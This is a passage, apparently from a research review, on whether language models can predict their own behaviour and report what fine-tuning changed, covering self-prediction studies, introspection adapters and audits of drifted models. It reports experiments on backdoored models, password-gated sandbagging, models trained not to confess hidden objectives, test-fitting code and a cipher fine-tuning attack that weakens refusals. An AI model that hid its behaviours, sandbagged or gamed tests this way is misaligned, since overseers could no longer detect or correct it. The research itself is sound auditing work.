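| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, so more data did not close the gap. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points.

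Self-prediction training also improved the models' predictions of their less likely answers, even though the training examples contained only each model's most likely answer. Suppose a model asked to name an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. A perfect self-prediction of the answer's second letter would give "a" a probability of 70% and "e" 30%. On a test of this kind, self-prediction training cut Llama's average error from 23.0 to 8.7, whereas cross-prediction training cut it only to 21.3. Llama improved less on other properties.

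### Changing the behaviour and asking again

Binder and colleagues then made a model drift on purpose. They took the GPT-4o they had trained to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training data contained only plain answers, such as the next country in a list, and no questions about hypothetical behaviour. The training changed GPT-4o's answers to prompts it had not seen. On prompts where the answer had changed, GPT-4o's self-predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

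The self-predictions changed with the behaviour although nobody had retrained the model to predict itself, so they were more than a stored description of the old model. But the model still mispredicted its new behaviour on almost two-thirds of these prompts. To use this method, a developer would also need to have trained the model to predict itself before it drifted.

This experiment had no cross-predictor. Binder and colleagues argue that another model trained on the same data would be unlikely to change in the same way on unseen prompts. Their argument is plausible for an unrelated model but less so for a fork, though forks trained on the same data with different random seeds also diverge to some extent.

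### Self-simulation and long answers

Binder and colleagues favour *self-simulation* as the explanation. Given the words "Near the summits of Mount", the model's middle layers might settle on "Fuji" as the continuation, and later layers might then pick out its second letter, "u". If fine-tuning changed the continuation to "Everest", the prediction would change to "v" without further training. Self-simulation would explain why a model's self-predictions change when its behaviour does, but the researchers did not check this by examining the models' activations.

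Self-simulation should fail on long answers, because the model needs a full pass through its layers for every token and can't fit all of those passes into the single pass that produces the prediction. As expected, the trained models could not beat the most-common-answer rule when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of a response. This is a serious limitation for diagnosis, because flattery and harmful advice usually appear in long answers. Reasoning in writing before predicting might help, but the experiment did not allow it.

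The advantage also disappeared on the more practical question of whether a model would change its answer after a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. A developer with records of this behaviour could have given them to either model.

### The similarity objection

A gap between self-prediction and cross-prediction may also come from differences between the models. GPT-4o may predict Llama badly just because the two learned from different data and behave differently. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, argue that the comparison should be with a nearly identical model. If such a model predicts Llama as well as Llama predicts itself, Llama has no access to itself that the other model lacks.

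They tested 21 open models, with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters, and did not train them further. They began with pairs of sentences that differ in one feature, which makes one sentence grammatical and the other not. For each pair, they measured how much more likely a model is to write the first sentence than the second:

$$\Delta\text{Direct}=\log P(S_1)-\log P(S_2)$$

If the first sentence is eight times as likely, this comes to $\log 8\approx2.1$.

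They then asked the model for its judgement, with questions such as which sentence is better English, 1 or 2. They asked in both orders and averaged:

$$\Delta\text{Meta}=\tfrac12(m_1+m_2)$$

Here $m_1$ is the log-probability of choosing $S_1$ minus that of choosing $S_2$ when $S_1$ comes first, and $m_2$ is the same difference when $S_1$ comes second. Suppose a model favours $S_1$ by 1.0 but also has a bias of 0.5 towards answering "1". Then $m_1$ is 1.5 and $m_2$ is 0.5, and their average recovers the preference of 1.0.

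For every pair of models A and B, including each model paired with itself, Song and colleagues correlated A's ΔMeta with B's ΔDirect across the sentence pairs. A high correlation means A's judgements predict B's probabilities. They also measured how similar A and B are by correlating their ΔDirect scores. They then used a regression to test whether A's judgements predict A's own probabilities better than expected from A's similarity to itself.

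For example, suppose A's judgements have a correlation of 0.20 with its own probabilities, 0.12 with those of an unrelated model, and 0.20 with those of a near-twin. Similarity between the models then explains the whole difference between 0.20 and 0.12, so the difference isn't evidence of self-knowledge.

Song and colleagues found no sign of privileged access. A model's judgements predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted the probabilities of a version with another random seed, or of its base or instruction-tuned counterpart. After the adjustment for similarity, the correlation between a model's judgements and its own probabilities was slightly lower than expected. A second experiment, in which models judged which of two words better continues a text, gave the same result. The texts included nonsense sentences and random strings of words, which have no correct answer that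 could make all the models agree.

Song and colleagues' experiment comes closer to a sibling test than Binder's comparison of GPT-4o with Llama. The two results are compatible, because Binder's models also predicted themselves poorly before they were trained to do so, and Song and colleagues did no such training. Their questions were about English rather than about the model. A model may correctly judge a sentence ungrammatical and still give it a high probability because its words are common, and this mismatch would not be a mistake about itself. Even within one model, the correlation between judgements and probabilities never exceeded 0.25 on the grammar test.

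Comparing a model with a near-twin also makes a real advantage in self-prediction hard to detect, because the advantage can appear only in answers on which the two models differ. Song and colleagues calculated each grammar correlation over the same 294 sentence pairs, so an advantage confined to the few pairs on which two near-twins differ would hardly have changed the correlation.

### Describing internal features

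Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested whether models can learn to describe their own activations. They took features of Llama-3.1-8B from a sparse autoencoder, inserted each feature's direction into an explainer model as if it were a word, and trained the explainer to produce the feature's description, such as "city names". The table gives scores out of 100. The middle column shows a judge model's rating of descriptions of features left out of training. The last column shows how well descriptions of full activations, which were not used in training, predicted where those activation patterns would be strong.

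| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | Unseen features | Full activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, an earlier release | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned from the target | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, activations matched first | 74.1 | 33.8 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access, but similarity between models seems to explain most of their results. Llama-3.1-8B beat both Qwen and the 70-billion-parameter Llama, but its close relatives were nearly as good, and just as good on unseen features. The 70-billion-parameter model needed a layer to translate the target's activations into its own format, and training that layer beforehand nearly tripled its score on full activations. Li and colleagues also suggest that a model explains a target better when their activations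 are similar. An unchanged parent could therefore probably learn to describe the features of its drifted fork if the developer supplies the fork's activations.

### Predicting the effect of a change to the prompt

In another experiment, Li and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with an added line such as "Hint: A". They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on Qwen's behaviour to predict whether Qwen's answer would change without the hint, and if so, to what. Qwen's predictions were completely right 83.4% of the time and Llama's 58.1%, but the experiment didn't include a close relative of Qwen.

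*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested a much wider range of behaviour. An investigating model looked for odd responses to prompts taken mostly from real chatbot conversations, then edited the prompts and ran them again. In one case, Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts to explain a short program that returns random whole numbers from 2 to 11. When the investigator renamed the program's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma got the range wrong in only 1 of 30 attempts.

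The researchers turned such experiments into yes-or-no questions about whether an edit would change the behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 24,000 questions about itself and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same questions about Qwen, then reversed the roles. The model trained on its own behaviour did not outperform the other model in either case.

Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why their result differs from Li's. Privileged access may be fragile, as Binder's failure to find it for hints also suggests. Alternatively, a private signal may help only after both models have learned the target's general habits, which takes longer when the questions are varied. Li's results on feature descriptions are evidence against this second explanation, because the target's lead over Qwen was largest when training data was scarce.

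Another possible explanation is that the predictors in Karvonen's experiment could read the target's actual response. Claude Opus 4.8 read the same conversations without any training on the target and did about as well as the trained models. When an outsider can learn that much from a conversation, privileged access adds less. In Li's hint test, by contrast, the explainer had to supply the new answer, which Qwen could find by working through the question as it usually would.

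*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) used nine kinds of question about a model's own behaviour and found that recent models make simple mistakes. When the researchers added a short misleading statement to a maths problem, GPT-5.5 changed its answer from 623 to 622 in 9 of 10 trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all 10, though both had predicted no change. Claude Opus 4.7 predicted a 92% chance that its code for one task would use certain built-in functions, but only one of its five attempts did.

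Zeng and colleagues also show that a model can score highly without any self-knowledge. If an edit changes a model's answer only 5% of the time, always predicting "no change" is right 95% of the time. They therefore subtract the score of the best constant guess. They found that reinforcement learning improved the remaining score in three families of open models, but found no consistent evidence that the gains came from privileged access.

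### Do a model's own explanations help more?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured self-knowledge indirectly. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient with a given profile has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, then forecasts the first model's answer about a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

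$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

If the explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is $0.06/0.20$, or 30%.

To test for privileged access, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations produced gains of 30% to 36%, and the replacements produced gains of 28% to 33%. Across the five families, the advantage of a model's own explanations ranged from 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, and all five 95% intervals excluded zero.

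The advantage is real but small, since the replacement explanations gave 88% to 95% of the benefit. Part of the advantage may arise because some models reason in writing first and can refer to that reasoning when they explain themselves. The Gemma models, which don't do this, had the smallest advantage. Mayne and colleagues also excluded replacements from the same family, so a sibling's explanation might have worked as well as the model's own.

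### Predicting rates over many situations

A developer who suspects drift usually wants to know how often a model does something, and in which situations. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested predictions of these rates on nine sets of behavioural tests and 12 models, three of them frontier models run both with and without reasoning. In their sycophancy test, for example, each situation is an academic subject, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates, where zero means no relationship.

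| Who predicts, and from what | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, from its measured rates in other situations | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, from those same rates | 0.28 |
| The model, from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general, from the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models, asked about themselves, from the exact questions (averaged) | 0.35 |
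| Nobody: the average measured rates of the other models | 0.53 |

Claude Sonnet 4, the outside analyst, predicted modestly better than the model itself when both had the same record (95% interval for the difference: 0.02 to 0.19). It was not a sibling of the models it studied, and it may simply have been better at the task than some of them. But Blandfort and Pawar also found that models gained no more from their own records than from another model's, so the useful information seems to have been in the record. Frontier models' self-reports were not detectably better than smaller models', though the data could not rule out a small improvement.

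Asking models about "you" also biased their answers. When they had only a description and a high rate would be harmful, models predicted rates for themselves that were on average 15 percentage points lower than those they predicted for AI agents in general. A drifted model's assurance that it would not do something harmful is therefore weak evidence.

Other models' behaviour mostly shows which situations are difficult for all models, whereas drift is a change in one model, so the high score in the last row doesn't mean that relatives can reveal drift. The more relevant figure is how much self-prediction adds after accounting for other models' measured behaviour. Predictions from a description added nothing detectable. Predictions from the exact questions had a remaining correlation of 0.12, which may reflect careful reading of the questions rather than self-knowledge.

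Blandfort and Pawar suggest why Binder's models did better. The second letter of a short answer depends on something the model computes in a single pass, so training can connect a report to it, whereas a rate over many conversations is not present in any one pass. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour, the models learned some narrow self-predictions, but the training also changed their behaviour, so the predictions partly described the models as they had been before training. A developer who tries this on a drifted model should measure its behaviour again afterwards.

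### Concept injection

Other evidence for self-knowledge concerns a model's current activations rather than its future behaviour. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested this with *concept injection*, recording the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and adding it to a model's activations during an unrelated conversation. He told the model that he might have injected a thought and asked whether it noticed one. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best setting. Sometimes it did so before the concept had influenced its output, so it could not have inferred the answer from its own text.

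This is evidence that the model has access to an internal state that someone reading the conversation would not. The experiment did not test whether the model can predict what it will do in other conversations. Blandfort and Pawar point out that Lindsey's effect was stronger in more capable models, while they found no such trend for predictions of behaviour.

The injected pattern also differs from ordinary drift because it appears suddenly in a model whose weights have not changed. Minder and colleagues found that fine-tuning can add a similar shift to the activations. That shift is present in every conversation, so the model may have nothing to compare it with, but a developer with both checkpoints can measure it directly.

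### Has anyone tested true forks?

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) ran the closest thing to a test of two forks. They trained Qwen3-8B to state how its answer would change if they removed a cue, such as a hint. All the training explanations described the original checkpoint, and a penalty kept the model's other behaviour close to that checkpoint, though it still drifted a little. Where the drift had changed the correct explanation, the model's explanation fitted its current behaviour better than the original's in 79% of cases for hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty, the behaviour drifted further and the explanations fitted the original better.

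Qwen tended to describe itself even when it was trained on explanations of another model. Guo and colleagues replaced its training explanations with ones about Llama, and the two sets agreed in only 53% of cases. Qwen's explanations still matched its own behaviour better than they matched Llama's, though their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%.

There is also some evidence of a mechanism like self-simulation. When the researchers copied activations from one prompt into another, the copies that changed Qwen's answer most also tended to change its explanation most. The correlation was 0.89 with the penalty and 0.53 without it.

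They then trained further copies of Qwen in the same way but mixed in other material, such as chat logs or warm, empathetic dialogue that increases sycophancy. This gave them pairs of forks in which one had drifted more than the other. In all four set-ups, the more drifted fork explained its own behaviour better than the less drifted fork did. In a more extreme case, the added material was nonsense questions whose answers the model could learn only through training. The fork trained on them was right about its own behaviour on those questions 90.5% of the time, while the other fork did no better than chance.

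However, the less drifted fork had no records of the other's behaviour, so it could not have known the nonsense answers, and neither could any outsider without records. The experiment shows that a model's explanations can keep up with its drift, which an unchanged sibling's explanations can't do by themselves. It does not show what the sibling could have predicted from the same evidence. Unlike most deployed models, the drifted forks also learned to explain themselves during the training that changed them.

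None of these studies runs the full test on true forks. Li's comparison of Llama-3.1-8B with its instruction-tuned descendant gave both models the same training examples, but it concerned features rather than behaviour. For a full test, researchers would start with two forks of one checkpoint and make one drift. They would train both to predict the drifted fork from the same records, with a penalty like Guo's to limit further changes. They would then measure the drifted fork's behaviour again and score both forks only on new prompts where their own answers differ. If the drifted fork predicted those answers better across several random seeds, it would have access to information about itself that its sibling lacks. If the two did equally well, a developer could use the unchanged fork for the predictions.

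## Experiments that train models to report what fine-tuning changed

A plain description of a change, such as "I agree with users even when they are wrong", would help a developer more than predictions of individual answers. Models sometimes give such descriptions when asked, without being trained to. More recent experiments train them to do so, using siblings in which researchers planted a known change.

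### Self-description without training

*Tell me about yourself* (Betley et al., 2025) reported that models can describe habits they learned in fine-tuning, although nobody trained them to describe these habits. According to *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen et al., 2025), that work used three settings, in which fine-tuning taught a model to prefer a 50% chance of a large reward to a smaller certain one, to write insecure code, or to play a game where it tries to make the user say a secret word without using the word itself. For example, a model fine-tuned on insecure code can state "The code I write is insecure", according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026).

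Bozoukov and colleagues found that very small weight changes are enough for a model to describe behavior it learned in fine-tuning. They trained the smallest kind of LoRA adapter on one matrix in one layer. The models then described their risk-taking correctly in 100% of answers, their insecure code in 85% and their secret word in 56% to 66%. Using a single steering vector instead gave similar results. The vectors for risk and for insecure code pointed in nearly unrelated directions, and a vector from one setting produced correct descriptions in the other only 10% to 22% of the time.

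These results may have a simple explanation. Many of the questions, such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", needed only a one-word answer. A vector that pushes the model towards anything to do with risk would make it both gamble and answer "risk", so the answer would be true even if the model had not examined itself.

*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) tested whether models' self-reports change as the models are misaligned and then realigned. The researchers fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, which misaligned them, and then on correct answers or secure code to realign them. Across the 15 models, including the originals, harmfulness and self-rated harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79.

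The results for the repaired trivia models are less reassuring. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' average harmfulness fell from 0.71 before the repair to 0.43 after it, while their self-ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.14. The two measures are not strictly comparable, because the harmfulness score used the worst of ten answers to each prompt. Even so, the self-ratings fell much more than the harmfulness did, especially in the two smaller sizes.

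### One adapter for many siblings

*Diff Interpretation Tuning*, which Goel, Kim and colleagues introduced in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (October 2025), trains the ability directly. The researchers fine-tune many copies of one parent, each with a known change. They then train a single LoRA adapter $A$ that makes every copy describe its own change. If copy $i$ has weight difference $\Delta_i$, and $y_i$ is the correct answer to the question $q$, the adapter minimises

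$$L(A)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p\big(y_i\mid q;\ \theta_0+\Delta_i+A\big)$$

Training adjusts only the adapter $A$. Every copy receives the same question, so the answers can be more accurate than a fixed guess only if they depend on $\Delta_i$. The developer then attaches the trained adapter to a new copy and asks the question again. This method relies on all the copies having the same parent, because the adapter consists of adjustments to that parent's matrices.

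In the first of two settings, each of 4,760 copies brought up a particular topic, such as American basketball, only when the prompt began with a secret code. Goel and colleagues kept 100 copies out of the adapter's training. With the adapter attached, the Qwen3-4B copies scored 4.76 out of 5 for naming their topics, compared with 1.38 for a language model that guessed the topics from the copies' answers to 20 ordinary questions. The adapter did almost as well on copies triggered by an invisible character, a type of trigger absent from its training.

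The second setting used 8,860 copies, each fine-tuned on 100 invented news stories about one event. The stories were based on a headline that the copy had never seen. The adapter had to produce that headline, and it scored 4.22.

The adapters did not transfer between settings. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on the news copies and the news adapter 1.22 on the topic copies, hardly better than copies with no adapter (1.00 and 1.21). Adapters that Goel and colleagues trained to name the three-digit trigger code also failed, on all 100 test copies of each of five models. Naming a trigger may be harder than naming the behaviour because a model might recognise the trigger without storing it in readable form, as a program can with a password. Each adapter also learned to answer only one question, which is a problem for a developer who doesn't know what kind of change to ask about.

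### Introspection adapters

*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, April 2026) extended the method to a larger parent, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and to many more kinds of behaviour. It used the same loss, averaged over about 100 questions per sibling, such as whether the model has any unusual characteristics. The full collection had 682 siblings in eight families.

| Family | Siblings | Example |
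|---|---|---|
| Quirks | 100 | Mentions tidal pools in any context |
| Rare quirks | 100 | Occasionally adds made-up times |
| Backdoors | 100 | Introduces errors only when asked to fix spelling |
| Simple rules | 98 | Always chooses the cheapest home |
| Harmful roles | 100 | Plays down fire risks |
| Harmless roles | 100 | Acts as a safety-focused medical expert |
| Sandbagging | 28 | Answers maths questions correctly only with a password |
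| Obscured harm | 56 | Builds unhealthy dependence, often alongside harmless quirks |

*Sandbagging* means deliberately underperforming. For several families, Shenoy and colleagues removed explicit mentions of the behaviour from the training answers or mixed in ordinary conversations and false triggers, to stop the adapter from relying on superficial clues.

A second stage of training aimed to reduce invented reports. The researchers had kept 10% of the behaviours out of the first stage. They now attached the adapter to those siblings, collected its descriptions and had a judge model score each from 1 to 10. They paired descriptions scoring at least 7 with others scoring at least two points lower, and also paired true descriptions with descriptions of unrelated behaviours. *Direct preference optimisation* then trains the adapter to favour the better description $y^+$ over the worse one $y^-$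 by minimising

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y^+)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}-\log\frac{p(y^-)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability before this stage, $\beta$ is a constant and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the accurate description gains probability relative to the inaccurate one. This stage improved accuracy on new siblings from the training families, and more so on AuditBench.

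### Results on models trained not to confess

The 56 AuditBench models from Sheshadri and colleagues combine 14 behaviours with two ways of teaching them and two ways of training the model not to confess. Some of the models flatter the user, some subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some write code to fit particular tests and pass it off as a complete program. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 chats with each model, usually with one extra tool, and then submits ten guesses. A run succeeds if any of the ten is right. Each success rate is an average over 16 runs per model. With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time.

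In Shenoy and colleagues' comparison, the agent succeeded in 59% of runs with an introspection adapter and 53% with the next-best tool. It succeeded in 44% with the best method that uses a model's internals, which relies on a separate model trained to describe activations in words.

The adapter's lead may be smaller than this. The current version of AuditBench reports a 58.0% success rate for a tool that needs no siblings, in which a helper model writes the openings of texts and the suspect model continues them outside the chat format. However, the tool succeeded in 87% and 83% of runs on the two groups of models trained on invented documents, which implies only about 31% on those trained on example conversations.

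Shenoy and colleagues also tested the adapter on the auditing-game model, which has 52 planted beliefs about reward models. Across 100 general questions, the model reported 16 of the 52 related behaviours with the adapter and 2 without it. This is a good result for an adapter trained to report one behaviour per model.

Another test simulated an attack through a commercial fine-tuning service. Nine models had learned to answer harmful requests written in a cipher while behaving normally in plain text. A language model condensed the adapter's reports on each model into five guesses. These guesses included the weakened refusals in 57.8% of runs, but the reports never mentioned the cipher.

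The adapter helped larger models more. On new siblings from the training families, the share of correct reports rose from 37.7% for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% for one with 14 billion. Without the adapter, the share stayed below 10% at every size.

Adding more training families helped mainly with familiar kinds of change. Going from one family to seven raised the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on siblings with familiar changes from 20.5% to 64.4%. On Qwen versions of the AuditBench models, accuracy rose from 1.9% to 10.0% with five families and then levelled off. A developer worried about a particular kind of drift should therefore include siblings with that kind of drift in the training.

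### Invented reports and missing causes

When a model has none of the behaviours used in training, the adapter often makes it claim to have one. Shenoy and colleagues saw this most often when they attached the adapter to the unmodified parent.

The mix of siblings also affects the reports. In a comparison without the preference stage, including the harmless roles lowered the average rate of correct reports on AuditBench from 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues suspect that so many harmless examples discouraged the adapter from reporting harm. If so, the reports partly reflect how common each kind of behaviour was in the adapter's training data, regardless of what the model under study does.

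The test on sandbagging shows how hard such reports are to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute produced two models that hid their abilities, and ten detection methods failed to identify them reliably. With the adapter, 33.0% of these models' answers claimed some kind of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models, which do not sandbag. If 5% of models were sandbaggers, a single claim would raise the probability that a given model was one to only about 10%.

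More answers from the same model would help only if the false-positive rate were similar across harmless models, and Shenoy and colleagues had no harmless Llama models to check this. The models also usually got the details wrong. They typically claimed to fail at certain questions unless the user gave a password, which is what the sandbagging siblings in the training set did.

The auditing-game model's reports listed behaviours that resulted from its root objective, which was to score highly with reward models, but never the objective itself. Training the adapter on siblings whose many behaviours serve one purpose might help, but nobody has reported trying it.

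Chen, Lin and Shao (*Imprint Reader*, 2026) tried to prevent invented reports by including empty and random weight differences in training. These made up a quarter of each training batch, and the correct response to them was that nothing specific had changed. Their Reader, a fully retrained copy of Qwen3-14B, soon learned this response but described few real changes correctly. Given 100 attempts at each new weight difference, it produced at least one correct description for 2% of newly learned facts and 16% of behaviours. The Reader might also still invent reports about harmless fine-tunes, because their weight differences look quite different from random noise.

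### When the reference copy has already drifted

An introspection adapter learns to report how siblings differ from their parent. Shenoy and colleagues tested what happens when the parent has a fault, using two AuditBench models as parents. One gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and the other wrote programs to fit particular tests. For each parent, the team made new siblings, trained an adapter to report only the siblings' added behaviours, and attached the adapter to the parent.

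The parent models described their own hidden behaviours in 8% and 10% of answers. When the parent was sound and only the model under study had the behaviours, the rates were 22% and 26%. Without an adapter, neither model ever described its behaviour.

Suppose a developer investigates June's model using siblings made from May's checkpoint, but the fault entered in April. All the siblings carry the fault and none of the training answers mention it, so training teaches the adapter to leave it out. In this experiment, that reduced the number of correct reports by about 60%. Eight or ten in every 100 answers would still be correct, but the developer would have to tell them apart from invented reports. A low rate of reports is poor evidence that the model is sound, unless the developer has independent reasons to trust the parent checkpoint.

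The adapter still does better here than subtracting May's weights from June's, which removes a shared fault completely.

The obvious remedy is to make the siblings from a checkpoint that predates the fault and attach the adapter to June's model. The weight difference would then include the fault along with several months of other training, which may make the fault harder to read. Shenoy and colleagues did not test this. Their figures also come from only two behaviours and an adapter trained without the preference stage, so the size of the loss may differ elsewhere.

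### Changes that nobody planted

Ordinary drift is often a side effect the developer did not intend. In August 2026, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues published *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, which studies this case. They downloaded 213 adapters that other people had made for Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B. The adapters had many purposes, and most may have had nothing to do with safety.

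To find out what had changed, the researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its parent on 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as malware and fraud. A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmful compliance. If a fine-tuned model's average score in a category differed from its parent's by at least 0.08, they labelled the model "riskier" or "safer" in that category, and otherwise "unchanged". They trained introspection adapters to give these labels when asked, for example, how the model's safety had changed for malware.

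They also designed a *delta-aware* adapter. For an input $x$ to a layer with original weights $W_0$ and weight difference $\Delta W$, the two designs compute

$$\text{standard: } W_0x+\Delta W x+Ax\qquad\text{delta-aware: } W_0x+g(W_0x,\ \Delta W x)$$

Here $g$ is a small trained function that receives the effect of the fine-tuning as a separate input, whereas the standard adapter receives only the layer's input.

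The table gives the percentage of correct labels. "Constant guess" always gives the label most common in training. The probe is an ordinary classifier that reads the fine-tuned model's activations.

| Test | Constant guess | Probe | Standard adapter | Delta-aware adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New models, familiar categories: Qwen | 64.6 | 66.4 | 71.6 | 72.6 |
| New models, familiar categories: Gemma | 53.7 | 50.9 | 52.7 | 60.6 |
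| Familiar models, new categories: Qwen | 43.7 | 64.8 | 62.1 | 66.9 |
| Familiar models, new categories: Gemma | 45.0 | 64.7 | 60.9 | 61.2 |
| New models, new categories: Qwen | 48.4 | 45.0 | 47.0 | 56.3 |
| New models, new categories: Gemma | 51.0 | 47.1 | 43.6 | 51.9 |

A drifted model is new to the adapter, so the rows for new models matter most to a developer. On these models, the delta-aware adapter beat the constant guess by 7 to 8 points in familiar categories. In new categories, it gained 8 points on Qwen but only 1 on Gemma. These gains are uncertain because only about 20 of the models were new. Without an adapter, the models were right 13% to 32% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

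Yoshida and colleagues also trained adapters to write reports of 200 to 300 words on how a model's behaviour had changed. Both designs beat the unaided model in all six tests, and the delta-aware design scored highest. Unlike a classifier's label, such reports can suggest what to look for.

A developer can get more accurate labels by running the 1,523 prompts on both checkpoints. The adapter would be most useful to someone with hundreds of forks who has to decide which to test first.

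### Introspection or a learned decoder?

An introspection adapter might help a model express something it already represents about itself. Alternatively, it might be a decoder that has learned from examples which weight changes go with which descriptions. The first-order approximation gives one way to separate these possibilities. If it held, the logits for the model's answer would be

$$f(\theta_0)+J\Delta_i+JA$$

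The adapter's term, $JA$, is the same for every sibling, so differences between the siblings' reports would come from $J\Delta_i$, which is present even without the adapter. The adapter could only uncover those differences, for instance by making stock denials less likely. It could do more only by interacting with the weight difference in ways that this approximation ignores.

Some of the evidence fits the view that training uncovers an ability the model already has. In Qwen3-14B, adding one fixed vector to the activations at one layer multiplied the rate of correct reports by 2.38, and the smallest adapter on a single layer reached 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that their adapters mostly draw out a latent ability. They do not claim that the reports show privileged access in Binder and colleagues' sense.

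Other evidence also fits decoding. The false claims about passwords closely resemble the training answers, and Yoshida and colleagues' probe labelled changes about as well as the adapters in several tests. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) predicts an adapter's attributes and performance from its weights without running the parent model. The drifted model adds the fine-tuning's effect directly to a layer's output, whereas the delta-aware design passes it only through $g$. Adding it back directly made the results worse on average.

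Chen and colleagues describe their Reader as a separate model that temporarily takes on another model's weight difference, while Shenoy and colleagues describe a model that reports on itself with the help of an adapter. The set-up alone doesn't determine which description is right. Both methods add together the parent's weights, the weight difference and whatever the training for reports contributed, and the order of addition doesn't affect the resulting model.

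Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set a stricter standard for introspection, requiring the report to come from a representation of the model's own internal states, beyond the ordinary processing that produces its answers. They note that fine-tuning may create a task-specific mechanism instead of revealing a general capacity, and that accurate reports alone cannot show which has happened. None of the adapter experiments meets this standard.

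An auditor looking for leads can use a correct report whichever explanation is right. The explanation matters when the drift is unlike anything in the adapter's training, because a decoder would tend to return the nearest familiar description or miss the change. A failure to report a change would then be weak evidence that the model hadn't drifted.

The auditor can measure part of this risk by attaching the adapter to several matched controls and asking them the same questions. If sandbagging is reported as often in the controls' answers as in the drifted model's, those reports are not evidence of drift. Claims that appear mainly in the drifted model's answers still need a behavioural test on both checkpoints, because the adapter may be right about the kind of change but wrong about the details.

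## Evidence from deployed models

In most of these experiments, the researchers had caused the change themselves and knew what it was. People who use a commercial model see only its answers, which they can compare either with those of an older version that the company still offers or with answers they saved earlier.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI then offered side by side. These models are now obsolete, but the study shows how easily a change in a test score can mislead.

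GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% in its March version to 51.1% in its June version. This is weak evidence of a loss of mathematical ability, because the June version called almost all of the 1,000 test numbers composite, which was right about half the time because half of them were prime. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, which the March version gave. The June version usually gave only an answer, and the average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. Without the request, the March version scored only 59.6%, so about three-quarters of the fall came from the June version ignoring the request.

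GPT-4's March version answered 52% of 50 easy programming problems with code that ran and passed the tests, but its June version did so for only 10%. The June version had started to wrap its code in formatting marks. When Chen and colleagues removed everything that wasn't code, the June version's success rate was 70%, compared with 52% for the March version. The June version wrote better code, although software that ran its answers directly would have broken.

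On 1,506 questions from opinion polls, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between March and June. To check how much of this was chance, the researchers also asked each version the questions twice. The March version's answers differed on 42 questions (2.8%) and the June version's on 105 (7.0%). Kaplan calls this check the closest published counterpart of his null test. The 27% is far above both rates, so the opinions had clearly drifted. The June version was also less consistent than the March version, since chance would rarely produce such a wide gap between them.

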